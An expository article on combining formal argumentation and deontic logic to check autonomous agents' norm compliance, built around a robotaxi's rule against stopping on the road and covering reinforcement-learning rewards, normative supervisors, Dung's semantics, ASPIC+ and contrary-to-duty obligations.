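# Formal argumentation and normative reasoning for governing autonomous agents

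## Norms, learning agents and the question of compliance

A norm states what an agent ought to do, may do or must not do, or what counts as what, and it may come from the law, an employer or custom. Normative reasoning is the branch of logic and artificial intelligence that deals with norms. Formal argumentation, a neighbouring field, models a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and computes which of them can be accepted. Researchers combine the two to work out whether an autonomous agent, such as a robot, vehicle or program that acts without step-by-step instructions, complies with the norms that apply to it. This is hardest for agents that have learned their behaviour by trial and error, because such an agent can become very good at its task without containing any statement of the norms.

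*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, examines how a taxi company and law enforcement would apply a traffic rule against stopping on the road to a self-driving taxi. The company claims an exception because taxis need to stop briefly to let people in and out, but accepts that it lapses when the taxi is off duty. Law enforcement also rejects the exception when there is a parking spot close by or the road is a high-speed one. An on-duty taxi may therefore stop on an ordinary street to pick up a passenger if there is nowhere to park nearby, but the same stop breaks the rule if there is a parking spot close by.

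Real robotaxis run into this daily. According to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, a period in which use of its cars also surged. The Washington Times (2025) reported the company's position that most of the violations follow a drop-off, and that a car will typically pull into a restricted zone if the only other option is a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. This is an argument for an exception, which the city has evidently not accepted. The city has its own reasons, since its transit workers lost more than two hours of service time in 2024 to Waymo cars that parked illegally or hit transit vehicles. Ticket counts cannot settle the disagreement because they do not show which stops had a good excuse.

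The stopping rule so far depends on six yes-or-no facts (is the car stopped, is it on the road, is it a taxi, is it on duty, is there parking nearby, is the road a fast one), which give 2⁶ = 64 possible situations. A system that stores the prohibition, the four considerations above (taxi, off duty, parking nearby, fast road) and a record of which defeats which can derive the verdict for each situation when it needs it, with the reasons attached. A lookup table would need a separate row for each situation, and twenty facts would require more than a million rows. Whenever law enforcement added an exception, someone would have to find and rewrite every row it affected, and the table would not record the reasons for any verdict. Rules can also conflict, as when a police officer waves the taxi over and so obliges it to stop where the road rule forbids stopping. The company and the police may also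 want different verdicts in the same row.

### Regulative and constitutive norms

The rule about stopping is a regulative norm, one that obliges, permits or forbids something, often under a condition. In deontic logic, the logic of such norms, O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that it is permitted and F(p) that it is forbidden. A vertical bar introduces a condition, so O(p|q) means that p is obligatory if q holds, and likewise for P(p|q) and F(p|q). The taxi's rule becomes F(stop|on_road). A ban on speeding that applies everywhere needs no condition and is written F(speeding).

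In the usual treatment, each operator can be defined in terms of the others. Forbidding p is the same as obliging its absence, F(p) ↔ O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". Permitting p is the same as not obliging its absence, P(p) ↔ ¬O(¬p). The company's exception is a permission, P(stop|taxi). For a taxi on the road, both conditions hold, so F(stop) and P(stop) both follow. By the equivalences, this gives both O(¬stop) and ¬O(¬stop), which is a contradiction. A logic that allows exceptions therefore has to treat at least one of the two norms as defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but can be defeated by an exception or a stronger reason.

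Assessing compliance also requires distinguishing non-compliance from violation. A taxi that stops on the road under a valid exception is non-compliant only in the sense that its behaviour does not match what the norm requires. It commits a violation only if the norm is active (its condition is met) and no exception defeats it. Alcaraz makes this distinction explicitly, but notes that the more standard usage treats non-compliance and violation as the same thing.

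Before any of this can begin, someone has to decide what counts as "parking nearby". The taxi's sensors and maps supply distances and numbers of free spaces, but neither appears in the law. A constitutive norm connects the two by specifying that one fact counts as another. The philosopher John Searle described such norms as creating institutional facts from brute facts. For example, the brute fact that a person left a shop with an unpaid item can count as the institutional fact that the person stole it. Such a norm is usually written C(A, B|Y), which means "in context Y, A counts as B". The context matters because leaving without paying may not count as theft when the person is the shop's manager.

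In Alcaraz's taxi example, a car park within 40 metres that has at least ten free spaces counts as a parking spot nearby, and a highway counts as a high-speed road. Such definitions can greatly affect what taxis are allowed to do. Changing 40 metres to 400 would remove the exception for taxis in much of a city, even if the regulative norm stayed the same.

### How a taxi learns to stop in the wrong place

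Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the results. At each moment the agent is in a state, a description of its situation that might include its position, its speed and whether a passenger is on board. It chooses an action, receives a reward (a positive or negative number) and moves to a new state. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each step. The model uses probabilities because the same action can have different results. In one of Alcaraz's toy processes, one action moves the agent on 5% of the time and leaves it where it was the other 95%.

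What the agent ends up with is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Many methods reach it through Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the present step, R₁ for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is two steps away is worth 81 today. The agent does not calculate this sum from a known model of the world. It starts with rough guesses and corrects them after every step, and in the algorithm known as Q-learning the correction is

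Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes with each update.

Alcaraz gives invented Q-values for the taxi when a customer is standing nearby, a parking spot is close at hand and the speed limit is 50 kph. Stopping on the road at once has a Q-value of 100. Driving on to the parking spot is worth 80 at 70 kph, 60 at 50 kph and 40 at 30 kph, because the taxi loses points for every moment the customer waits. A policy that takes the highest Q-value stops on the road, which is a violation when a parking spot is nearby. Its second choice would be to break the speed limit by driving to the spot at 70 kph. The taxi correctly learned to make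 quick pick-ups, which is what the reward measured.

The obvious repair is to build a fine into the reward. A fine of 30 points for any violation would not change the taxi's choice here, because stopping would still be worth 70 and the best lawful option is worth 60. The fine has to exceed 40 before the taxi prefers to drive to the parking spot at the legal speed, and this threshold will be different on another street or with another customer. The fine also has to fall only on stops that no exception covers, so the designer must again work out how the rules on taxis, duty hours and car parks interact. Assigning punishments to pairs of states and actions is nonetheless the typical method, and Neufeld (2022) notes in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that there has been little discussion of a general way to choose the punishments and decide where they apply.

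### Agents that planned with norms

Researchers had built agents that respect norms for about two decades before they tried it with learned policies on any scale. In the early 1990s they wrote conventions into agents as simple restrictions, such as which side to take when two robots meet head-on. This approach is called regimentation, and it gives the agent no way to break the norm. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) grant that regimentation guarantees compliance, but object that it greatly restricts an agent's autonomy and that an agent may be unable to comply with every norm. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves the choice to the agent and punishes violations or rewards compliance.

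Much of this work extended the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has committed to. BOID, an architecture from 2001, added obligations. When desires and obligations conflicted, its "selfish" agents put desires first and its "social" agents put obligations first. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) classes the social agents as regimented, since they always choose actions that fulfil their obligations. Agents in NoA, another architecture of the 2000s, also always complied, because they had no goals of their own that could compete with a norm. ν-BDI, from 2015, adjusted ready-made plans to fit the norms but let the agent violate a norm when it could not otherwise reach its goal.

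*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes agents with this kind of discretion as norm-aware. They weigh how well a norm fits their goals, the penalty for breaking it and the likelihood of enforcement. A taxi of this kind would have some reason to park illegally where traffic wardens are scarce. The survey distinguishes norm-aware agents from norm-unaware agents, which an outside agency has to constrain, and from value-aware agents, which can also help make and revise the norms.

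Shams and colleagues built a planner that will deliberately violate a norm if doing so gives a higher score. In their example, it advises a team after an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 points and organising a survivors' camp 18. One norm forbids building a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5 points per violation. Another requires the team to stop distributing water once it detects poison, with a penalty of 10. Each norm lists its type, the action that triggers it, the action it targets, a deadline and a penalty, so the shelter rule is written ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩. The program produced three candidate plans. The first achieves only the hospital and scores 25. The second achieves both goals but breaks the shelter rule twice, for 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. The third achieves both with no violation and scores 43, so the planner recommends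 it. Without the third plan, it would recommend the second, despite the two violations, over the first, which has none.

Shams and colleagues defend that result on the grounds that an agent may be better off violating a norm that blocks an important goal or compliance with a more important norm. Alcaraz takes nearly the opposite view, that an agent is usually obliged to follow a norm and may not violate it for a large enough reward. For traffic law, Alcaraz's position seems the safer starting point, because a norm whose penalty can be weighed against rewards protects people only as well as somebody has guessed the right penalty. But Alcaraz's position needs a good account of exceptions, or it becomes as rigid as regimentation. The earthquake planner has no such account, since its norms are only obligations and prohibitions. Shams and colleagues leave permissions, including those that serve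 as exceptions, to future work.

Learned policies reopened the question of compliance because they lack the information these planners relied on. As Shams and colleagues put it, an agent can choose between compliance and violation in this way only if it has access to all the available plans and can tell how its choice affects each of them. A trained taxi has a table of Q-values, or a neural network that approximates one, instead of a list of plans with the norms marked on them. Neither the table nor the network records that a stop was a violation or why. Alcaraz accordingly divides the field into three groups of methods. Top-down methods reason from explicit norms and can show their steps, but they struggle in large, uncertain environments. Bottom-up methods learn well in such environments but offer no guarantee about what they have learned. Hybrid methods keep the learned policy and add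 a normative supervisor, a separate reasoning module that judges the agent's actions against norms.

### Where a verdict can enter

Before the agent acts, a supervisor can check the available actions and remove those that would be violations, leaving the policy to pick the best of the rest. This works even on an agent that can't be retrained. However, the supervisor has to judge a prediction, sometimes in less than a second, and Alcaraz considers it unrealistic to work out in advance what is legitimate when the agent sees only part of a crowded and uncertain environment. This method can also be short-sighted, because an action that complies now can lead to a situation where every remaining option breaks a rule.

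During training, the supervisor can evaluate the situation after the taxi acts and send a signal if the taxi has committed a violation. In Neufeld's version, a theorem prover applies the relevant norms to determine whether the agent is punished. Over many repetitions, the agent can learn to avoid actions that lead to a violation several steps later, which a check on the next move alone would miss. However, the norms are then fixed in what the agent has learned. If a city introduces a new parking rule after training, adding it to the supervisor is not enough to ensure that the taxi obeys it.

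The last opportunity to check compliance comes after something has gone wrong. In Alcaraz's design, the models of which norms the taxi company and the police consider to be in force are needed only for training, so the operator can remove them from the deployed taxi and keep their contents private. After an accident, an investigator reconnects them and computes which norms were active and which were defeated in the taxi's situation. This can establish that a stop was a violation because there was a parking spot nearby, but it gives only hints about why the policy chose to stop. Because the models may contain a company's confidential arrangements, Alcaraz proposes that investigators obtain a warrant first, as the police must before searching a house.

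## Which arguments survive: abstract and structured argumentation

A supervisor judging the taxi's stop must work out which arguments survive all the objections from the company and the police. The usual method goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which formalizes the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information, such as the taxi being off duty, can overturn an earlier conclusion.

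An argumentation framework is a pair (Args, attacks), where Args is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (b, a), each meaning that b attacks a. It can be drawn as a graph with arguments as dots and attacks as arrows. The framework does not include what the arguments claim, which is why this kind of argumentation is called abstract.

Two ideas do most of the work. A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. And S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. The other definitions follow:

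| Set | Formal condition on S | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | S is conflict-free and S ⊆ F(S) | A position that does not contradict itself and can answer every attack |
| Complete extension | S is conflict-free and S = F(S) | An admissible position that includes everything it can defend |
| Grounded extension | S is the smallest set with S = F(S) | Only what a reasoner has to accept |
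| Preferred extension | S is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it | A position that has taken on as much as it can defend |
| Stable extension | S is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside S | A position that has an answer to everything it leaves out |

Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and the grounded extension is a subset of every complete extension. A semantics is a rule for picking out extensions, such as "take the grounded one".

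### The grounded extension, step by step

Alcaraz illustrates the definitions with four arguments and the attacks b→a, c→b, d→a and d→c. The letters could stand for anything. Suppose a taxi is driving down a street and the arguments are these:

- a: stop here, because the passenger wants to get out.
- b: do not stop here, because a sign forbids it.
- c: the sign no longer counts, because the date on it has passed.
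- d: drive on and obey the sign, because a police officer has just ordered it.

The grounded extension is the set reached by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until nothing changes. F(∅) contains the arguments with no attackers, since these need no defence. Only d qualifies, so F(∅) = {d}.

The next step is to compute F({d}). The only attacker of b is c, and d attacks c, so d defends b. It can't defend a or c, because d attacks both and nothing attacks d. So F({d}) = {b, d}.

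Applying F again still gives {b, d}, since d attacks both a and c. The grounded extension is therefore {b, d}, so the sign stands and the taxi should drive on. Argument b survives the attack from c because d attacks c. This is called reinstatement. An exception to an exception works the same way, as when a nearby parking spot restores the ban on stopping for an on-duty taxi.

Tracing the attacks backwards in this graph soon leads to an argument without attackers. Dung proved that a framework with no endless chain of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite graph can have an endless chain only if it has a cycle. In a finite graph without cycles, such as the one for the taxi's stopping rule, the designer therefore gets the same result from any of these semantics.

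### Where the semantics part company

The simplest cycle is a mutual attack, as in a standard example called the Nixon diamond. Argument A is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and argument B is that he was not, because he was a Republican. Both arguments are attacked, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {A} is admissible because A attacks its only attacker, B, and {B} is admissible for the same reason. These two sets are the preferred extensions and also the stable ones. A third argument, C, breaks the tie if it attacks B and nothing attacks C. The only extension is then {A, C} under all the semantics.

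Suppose three arguments form a cycle in which A attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. To defend A, a set must contain an argument that attacks B. Only C does, but A attacks C, so no conflict-free set can contain A and defend it. The same reasoning rules out B and C. Only the empty set is admissible, so it is both the grounded extension and the only preferred one. There is no stable extension, because the empty set attacks nothing.

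Dung gives an example with five people, any two of whom may marry. One man and one woman love each other. The other three form a love triangle, in which the first loves the second, the second loves the third and the third loves the first. The only preferred extension contains just the couple's marriage. Stable semantics gives no extension, so it doesn't accept even that marriage, which nobody contests. Dung used the example against a common opinion of the time, that a knowledge base without a stable solution must contain a bug. The program here is correct, and it has no stable solution because of whom the three people love. For a supervisor that uses stable semantics, though, having no extension is a serious drawback. Three arguments in a loop about one norm would leave it with no verdict on any other norm in the graph, unless each norm has its own graph, as in Alcaraz's design.

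### Cautious and bold verdicts

When there are several extensions, whether an argument is accepted depends on how many of them it must belong to. Sceptical acceptance requires it to be in every extension, and credulous acceptance requires it to be in at least one. Under preferred semantics, both arguments about Nixon are credulously accepted, but neither is sceptically accepted. Grounded semantics always gives exactly one extension, so the two standards are equivalent under it.

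Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, says that whether to reason sceptically or credulously depends on the use. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty must reason sceptically, but a software agent with two conflicting goals can sensibly reason credulously, since it will then achieve at least one of them.

When norms govern an agent, the agent has to act and the supervisor has to judge. Suppose the norm against stopping and the exception for taxis attack each other. Grounded semantics leaves the norm undecided, but the taxi has stopped and the supervisor must decide whether to report a violation. Alcaraz's supervisor first tries to settle the tie with a ranking of the stakeholders. If that fails, it treats the norm as rejected and reports no violation, so caution about the norm leads to leniency towards the taxi. That may be tolerable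 for a parking rule, but a designer could well want the opposite default for a rule that protects pedestrians.

Preferred semantics would give two extensions, one in which the norm stands and one in which the exception does. The supervisor can use either, but it can't combine arguments from both, because together they are not conflict-free. It also needs a fixed way of choosing between them, since a random choice could lead it to punish a stop one day and excuse an identical stop the next.

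Grounded semantics also misses some conclusions that seem safe to draw. In one of Prakken's examples, A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D. Let D be the norm against stopping and C the exception for taxis. A is the police's argument, based on the map, that the taxi is on a high-speed road. B is their argument, based on the camera, that it is on a side street with a parking spot nearby. Whichever is right, the exception fails and the norm stands, so the preferred extensions {A, D} and {B, D} both contain D. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. Both A and B come from the police, so a ranking of stakeholders can't decide between them, and under Alcaraz's default the taxi would not be found in violation, even though both accounts of the road support that finding.

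Prakken declines to call either semantics wrong here and says instead that D is justified in a weaker sense, since the arguments that defend it are themselves disputed. For compliance, preferred semantics seems to give the better answer, because the map and the camera place the taxi in different locations but lead to the same conclusion about whether it may stop.

### The cost of computing an answer

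Alcaraz recommends grounded semantics because it is quick to compute and always gives a single extension. For graphs with mutual attacks, self-attacks or other cycles, Alcaraz advises using something like preferred semantics, which can take a lot of computation.

The grounded extension is quick to compute because every round of the calculation either adds an argument or ends the calculation. With n arguments, at most n rounds can add anything, and each needs only a pass over the attacks, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the graph. For graphs without cycles, *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which applies argumentation to conversations with language models, cites a time bound proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. In Alcaraz's test on a graph of about 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, the grounded computation took 6 milliseconds on average, in Python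 on a laptop processor.

That is fast enough to check a car's next move. But over the two million learning steps that Alcaraz uses for training, a graph of this size would take three hours and 20 minutes for each norm. The taxi's actual graphs have at most a handful of arguments, and a whole training run takes about ten minutes.

Preferred extensions are harder partly because there can be so many of them. Twenty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments, 40 arguments in all, have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 preferred extensions, one for each way of choosing one argument from every pair. Deciding whether an argument is in at least one preferred extension is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set is admissible and contains the argument, but the known general methods for finding such a set can take exponential time.

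Deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension is harder still. *Grounded Continuation* gives the problem's complexity as Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, where a problem is thought to stay hard even for a machine that can get answers to NP questions instantly. No known algorithm for listing preferred extensions guarantees a reasonable (polynomial) wait between one and the next. These results describe the worst case; with only five arguments, a program can check all 32 subsets.

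### Inside the arguments

In the example of the sign and the passenger, b attacks a but a does not attack b. This is odd, because one is a reason to stop and the other a reason not to, so the conflict runs both ways. Without the expired date and the police officer, b would win in the graph as drawn, but would only tie if a attacked it back. Whoever drew the graph evidently thought that a traffic sign outranks a passenger, but the graph does not show that judgement.

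Modgil and Prakken (2017) make a more general version of this complaint, that Dung's approach is too abstract to give any guidance on how to model a dispute. Two people can draw different graphs of the same case, and the mathematics works equally well on both. Structured argumentation tries to fix this by building each argument from premises and rules and deriving the attacks from the arguments' contents. ASPIC+, a widely used framework of this kind, grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken explain it in a tutorial, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*.

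The designer supplies a logical language, premises and rules. Some premises are axioms, which no argument can attack, and the rest are ordinary premises, which may be false. A strict rule, written p → q, guarantees its conclusion when its conditions hold, while a defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. The simplest argument is a single premise. Applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a larger argument, with the existing ones as its sub-arguments.

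There are then three ways to attack an argument:

- Undermining: the attacker's conclusion contradicts one of the target's ordinary premises.
- Rebutting: the attacker's conclusion contradicts something that the target concluded by a defeasible rule.
- Undercutting: the attacker concludes that a defeasible rule in the target does not apply here. To make this expressible, each such rule r has a name n(r) in the language, and the undercutting argument has the conclusion ¬n(r).

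The tutorial illustrates all three with one story. We believe that John was in Holland Park this morning, and Holland Park is in London, so it follows strictly that John was in London. Then Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. This undermines the argument, because it contradicts the premise that John was in the park. Suppose we now support that premise by adding that we saw him while jogging there and that our senses are usually accurate. The claim that John was in the park is now the conclusion of a defeasible step, and Jan's testimony rebuts it. Finally, we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This undercuts the argument from Jan's testimony, because the rule that witnesses usually tell the truth does not cover witnesses with a motive to lie. It removes the reason for believing Jan but is not evidence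 about where John was.

Nobody can rebut or undercut a strict step, because anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. Some logicians would use only strict rules, adding a premise such as "the witness is normal" for others to attack. One objection is that in classical logic a strict rule "if P then Q" also gives "if not Q then not P", whereas a defeasible rule does not. Written as a strict rule, "men usually have no beard" leads to "anyone with a beard is usually not a man", which is absurd.

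A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than the part of the target it contradicts, whereas an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. The ranking of strength may come from the reliability of sensors or witnesses, priorities among rules, or the values the arguments promote. ASPIC+ then passes the successful attacks to a Dung framework, and the calculation proceeds as before.

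This explains the missing arrow in the taxi example. The passenger's request and the sign rebut each other, but the request is weaker, so only the sign's attack succeeds. The expired date undercuts the step from "there is a sign" to "stopping is forbidden", and this attack succeeds however highly the sign ranks. Treating d as a single argument was careless, because an ASPIC+ argument has only one conclusion. We have to split d into two arguments: the officer's order to drive on, which attacks a, and the officer's confirmation that the sign is valid, which attacks c.

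### What structure can guarantee

Once arguments have contents, we can ask whether the surviving ones make sense together. The tutorial adopts four requirements, known as rationality postulates, from Caminada and Amgoud (2007). An extension that contains an argument must contain all its sub-arguments. Its conclusions must include everything that follows from them by strict rules. They must not directly contradict each other, and what follows from them by strict rules must not lead to a contradiction either.

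These are easy to violate by accident. Suppose a man wears a ring, which suggests that he is married. He is also a party animal, which suggests that he is a bachelor. The designer has included the strict rule "married → not a bachelor" and ranks the party evidence above the ring. The argument from the ring to "not a bachelor" rebuts the argument for "bachelor", but the attack fails because the ring argument is weaker. The argument for "bachelor" cannot attack back, because "not a bachelor" came from a strict rule and "married" is not literally the negation of "bachelor". Every argument survives, so the system concludes both that the man is a bachelor and that he is not.

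Adding the reverse rule, "bachelor → not married", solves the problem. The party evidence then yields an argument that successfully rebuts "married", which also defeats "not a bachelor" because that conclusion depends on "married". ASPIC+ meets all four postulates if the strict rules include their reverses, the axioms are consistent and the ranking of arguments satisfies modest conditions.

Allowing direct attacks on strict conclusions seems a simpler fix, but when the two kinds of evidence rank equally, "married" and "bachelor" can both end up in one extension, without the strict consequences that would reveal the contradiction. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) avoids this with a version of ASPIC+ that tracks how strict rules support their conclusions. This version allows such attacks on any argument that uses a defeasible rule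 somewhere, and still satisfies five postulates under preferred semantics.

Structured argumentation answers the a charge that the attacks come from nowhere well, but it only partly answers the worry behind it. The postulates guarantee that the verdicts are coherent, but not that anyone wrote down the right traffic rules or ranked them correctly, and there is now much more to write down. Alcaraz lists the large number of inference rules as a drawback of Jiminy, an earlier supervisor that uses structured arguments, and stays with Dung's framework because its simplicity suits practical systems. That seems reasonable for a norm with four possible exceptions and counter-exceptions, since a traffic lawyer could check every attack in a few minutes, but it would be much harder to defend for a graph with 13,000 attacks.

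## Exceptions, conflicts and duties that follow a violation

Structured argumentation works with whatever rules its designer supplies. Rules about what ought to happen need special care because people break them, grant exceptions to them and issue them without checking them for consistency. Standard deontic logic handles all three problems badly, and its failures explain much about later deontic logics.

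The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains the system in terms of possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. Some of these worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual one, and there is always at least one such world. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, P(p) if p holds in at least one, and F(p) if p holds in none. The actual world need not be acceptable, so an agent can fail to do what it ought to do. Every logical truth is obligatory, since it holds in every world, and two more principles follow:

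- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If "p implies q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Obligations never conflict.

The arrow here is the plain "if … then" of propositional logic, which is true whenever its first part is false.

Principle D is hard to reconcile with everyday conflicts between obligations. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses someone who has agreed to meet a friend for dinner when her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. By common sense, the child comes first. In standard deontic logic the two obligations produce a contradiction, and because anything follows from a contradiction, every act becomes obligatory.

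The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that removing D does not help. Suppose an officer orders a taxi to stop on a road where the law forbids stopping, so that O(stop) and O(¬stop) both hold. The statement "if the taxi stops, then if it does not stop, it hits a pedestrian" is a logical truth, because its two conditions cannot both be true. Logical truths are obligatory, so applying K twice, once for each obligation, gives O(hit a pedestrian).

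### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the logic also fails when nobody has issued conflicting orders. His example concerns a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

These sentences describe an ordinary situation. They are consistent, and none follows from the others, so a good formalisation should preserve both features. If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", sentence 1 is O(g) and sentence 4 is ¬g, but there are several ways to write the other two.

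| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | Contradiction: O(t) and O(¬t) |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

The first row is closest to the English. In that row, sentences 1 and 2 give O(t) by principle K, and sentences 3 and 4 give O(¬t) by ordinary logic. Together, these two obligations contradict D.

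In the second row, Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if Jones does not go" is false in all of them and any conditional that starts with it is true. Sentence 3 therefore adds nothing to sentence 1. Sentence 1 also implies O(¬g → t), which is the opposite of sentence 3's instruction for the case where Jones does not go.

The third row has the same defect in the actual world. Jones does not go, so g → O(t) is automatically true, and so is "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down".

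Almost everyone now agrees with Chisholm that sentence 3 needs a conditional obligation, O(¬t|¬g), that cannot be built from O and the plain arrow. They still disagree about when a reasoner may drop the condition. Factual detachment derives O(q) from p and O(q|p), while deontic detachment derives it from O(p) and O(q|p). In Jones's case, factual detachment gives O(¬t) and deontic detachment gives O(t), so a logic cannot allow both without restriction.

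Supporters of factual detachment reply that sentence 2 only describes what Jones should do in ideal circumstances, and that he needs advice for the actual ones. Forrester's 1984 example makes this reply harder to accept: if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Under unrestricted factual detachment, the fact that Doe is going to kill her obliges him to kill her gently, even while he could still refrain from killing her.

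The other camp reads O(q|p) as meaning that q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. On this reading, Jones's staying at home does not change what he ought to do. But then it is unclear what use a conditional obligation is, if its condition can come true and nothing follows. Members of this camp often compromise by allowing factual detachment once p is settled, for example because it is too late to change.

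That compromise suits a supervisor. For example, a rule might require a taxi that has stopped illegally to switch on its hazard lights. While the taxi is still moving, the supervisor should reject the illegal stop rather than recommend it with the lights on. Once the taxi has stopped illegally, the duty to use the lights applies.

Someone promises to help a friend on Friday, fails to, and so ought to apologise on Saturday. In many logics, O(keep the promise) and O(apologise) together yield the odd conclusion O(keep the promise and apologise), as if the ideal were to do both. Carmo and Jones avoid this by separating ideal obligations (keep the promise and don't apologise) from actual ones (apologise). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that Carmo and Jones don't make clear which kind of obligation should guide action. The separation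 still seems useful for judging compliance, since an investigator wants to know both what went wrong and whether the agent then responded as it should have.

### A white fence is still a fence

Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, use the regulations for a holiday cottage to separate two kinds of rule that are easy to confuse:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
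3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Rules 2 and 3 both deal with a fence that rule 1 forbids, so a programmer might code both as exceptions and turn rule 2 into "there may be a fence if it is white". Hatschka and colleagues warn that this changes the meaning. White paint improves matters, but the fence is still undesirable. Counting violations shows the difference:

| Cottage | Rule 2 as a contrary-to-duty obligation | Rule 2 as an exception |
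|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | 0 | 0 |
| Inland, white fence | 1 | 0 |
| Inland, grey fence | 2 | 1 |
| By the sea, white fence | 0 | 0 |
| By the sea, grey fence | 0 | 0 |

Rule 1 forbids fences but has an exception for property by the sea, so a seaside owner with a fence violates nothing. An inland owner with a white fence still violates rule 1, and having painted it white only avoids a second violation. The requirement that the fence be white is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only because another rule has been violated.

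Standard deontic logic cannot express either rule properly. A white fence is a fence, so an obligation to have a white fence entails an obligation to have a fence, which contradicts rule 1. The seaside permission also contradicts rule 1, just as the taxi's exception contradicted the ban on stopping.

The last row of the table depends on Hatschka and colleagues' choice to treat rule 2 as a remedy for breaking rule 1, so that it lapses wherever rule 1 does. When they wrote the regulations as a logic program and ran it for a seaside cottage with a fence, neither of the two solutions required white paint. A local council that cared about fence colour for its own sake would want a different answer.

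Contrary-to-duty obligations also differ in whether fulfilling them makes up for breaking the primary duty. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls them compensatory if it does. The agent may then break the primary duty any number of times, provided that it fulfills the second duty each time. With a sub-ideal obligation, such as the white fence or the gentle murder, the agent should break the primary duty only when it has no choice. Parking fines can be read either way. A robotaxi company that budgets for its tickets is treating them as compensation, but a city presumably doesn't want it to do so when a parked car is blocking a bus.

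### How defeasible deontic logic reaches a verdict

Guido Governatori and several co-authors developed defeasible deontic logic, which handles exceptions and violations and requires little computation. A theory in this logic consists of facts, regulative and constitutive rules, and a superiority relation that specifies which of two conflicting rules prevails. Strict rules (→) and defeasible rules (⇒) work much as they do in ASPIC+, so a strict rule's arrow is not the "if … then" that caused the trouble with Jones. A third kind of rule, the defeater, written A ⇝ q, can block the opposite of q but cannot establish q.

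Defeaters are useful for explicit permissions. A rule that lets taxis stop should block the prohibition on stopping without creating a duty to stop. Neufeld contrasts this kind of strong permission, granted as an exception, with a weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, summarise the proof procedure. To prove a conclusion, the prover finds an applicable rule for it, lists the rules for the opposite, and rebuts each of them. It can rebut a rule by showing that the rule's condition fails, or by finding an applicable rule that is superior to it. Part of the taxi's stopping rule looks like this:

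- r1: on_road ⇒ O(¬stop)
- r2: taxi, on_duty ⇝ O(stop)
- r3: on_road, parking_nearby ⇒ O(¬stop)
- r3 > r2

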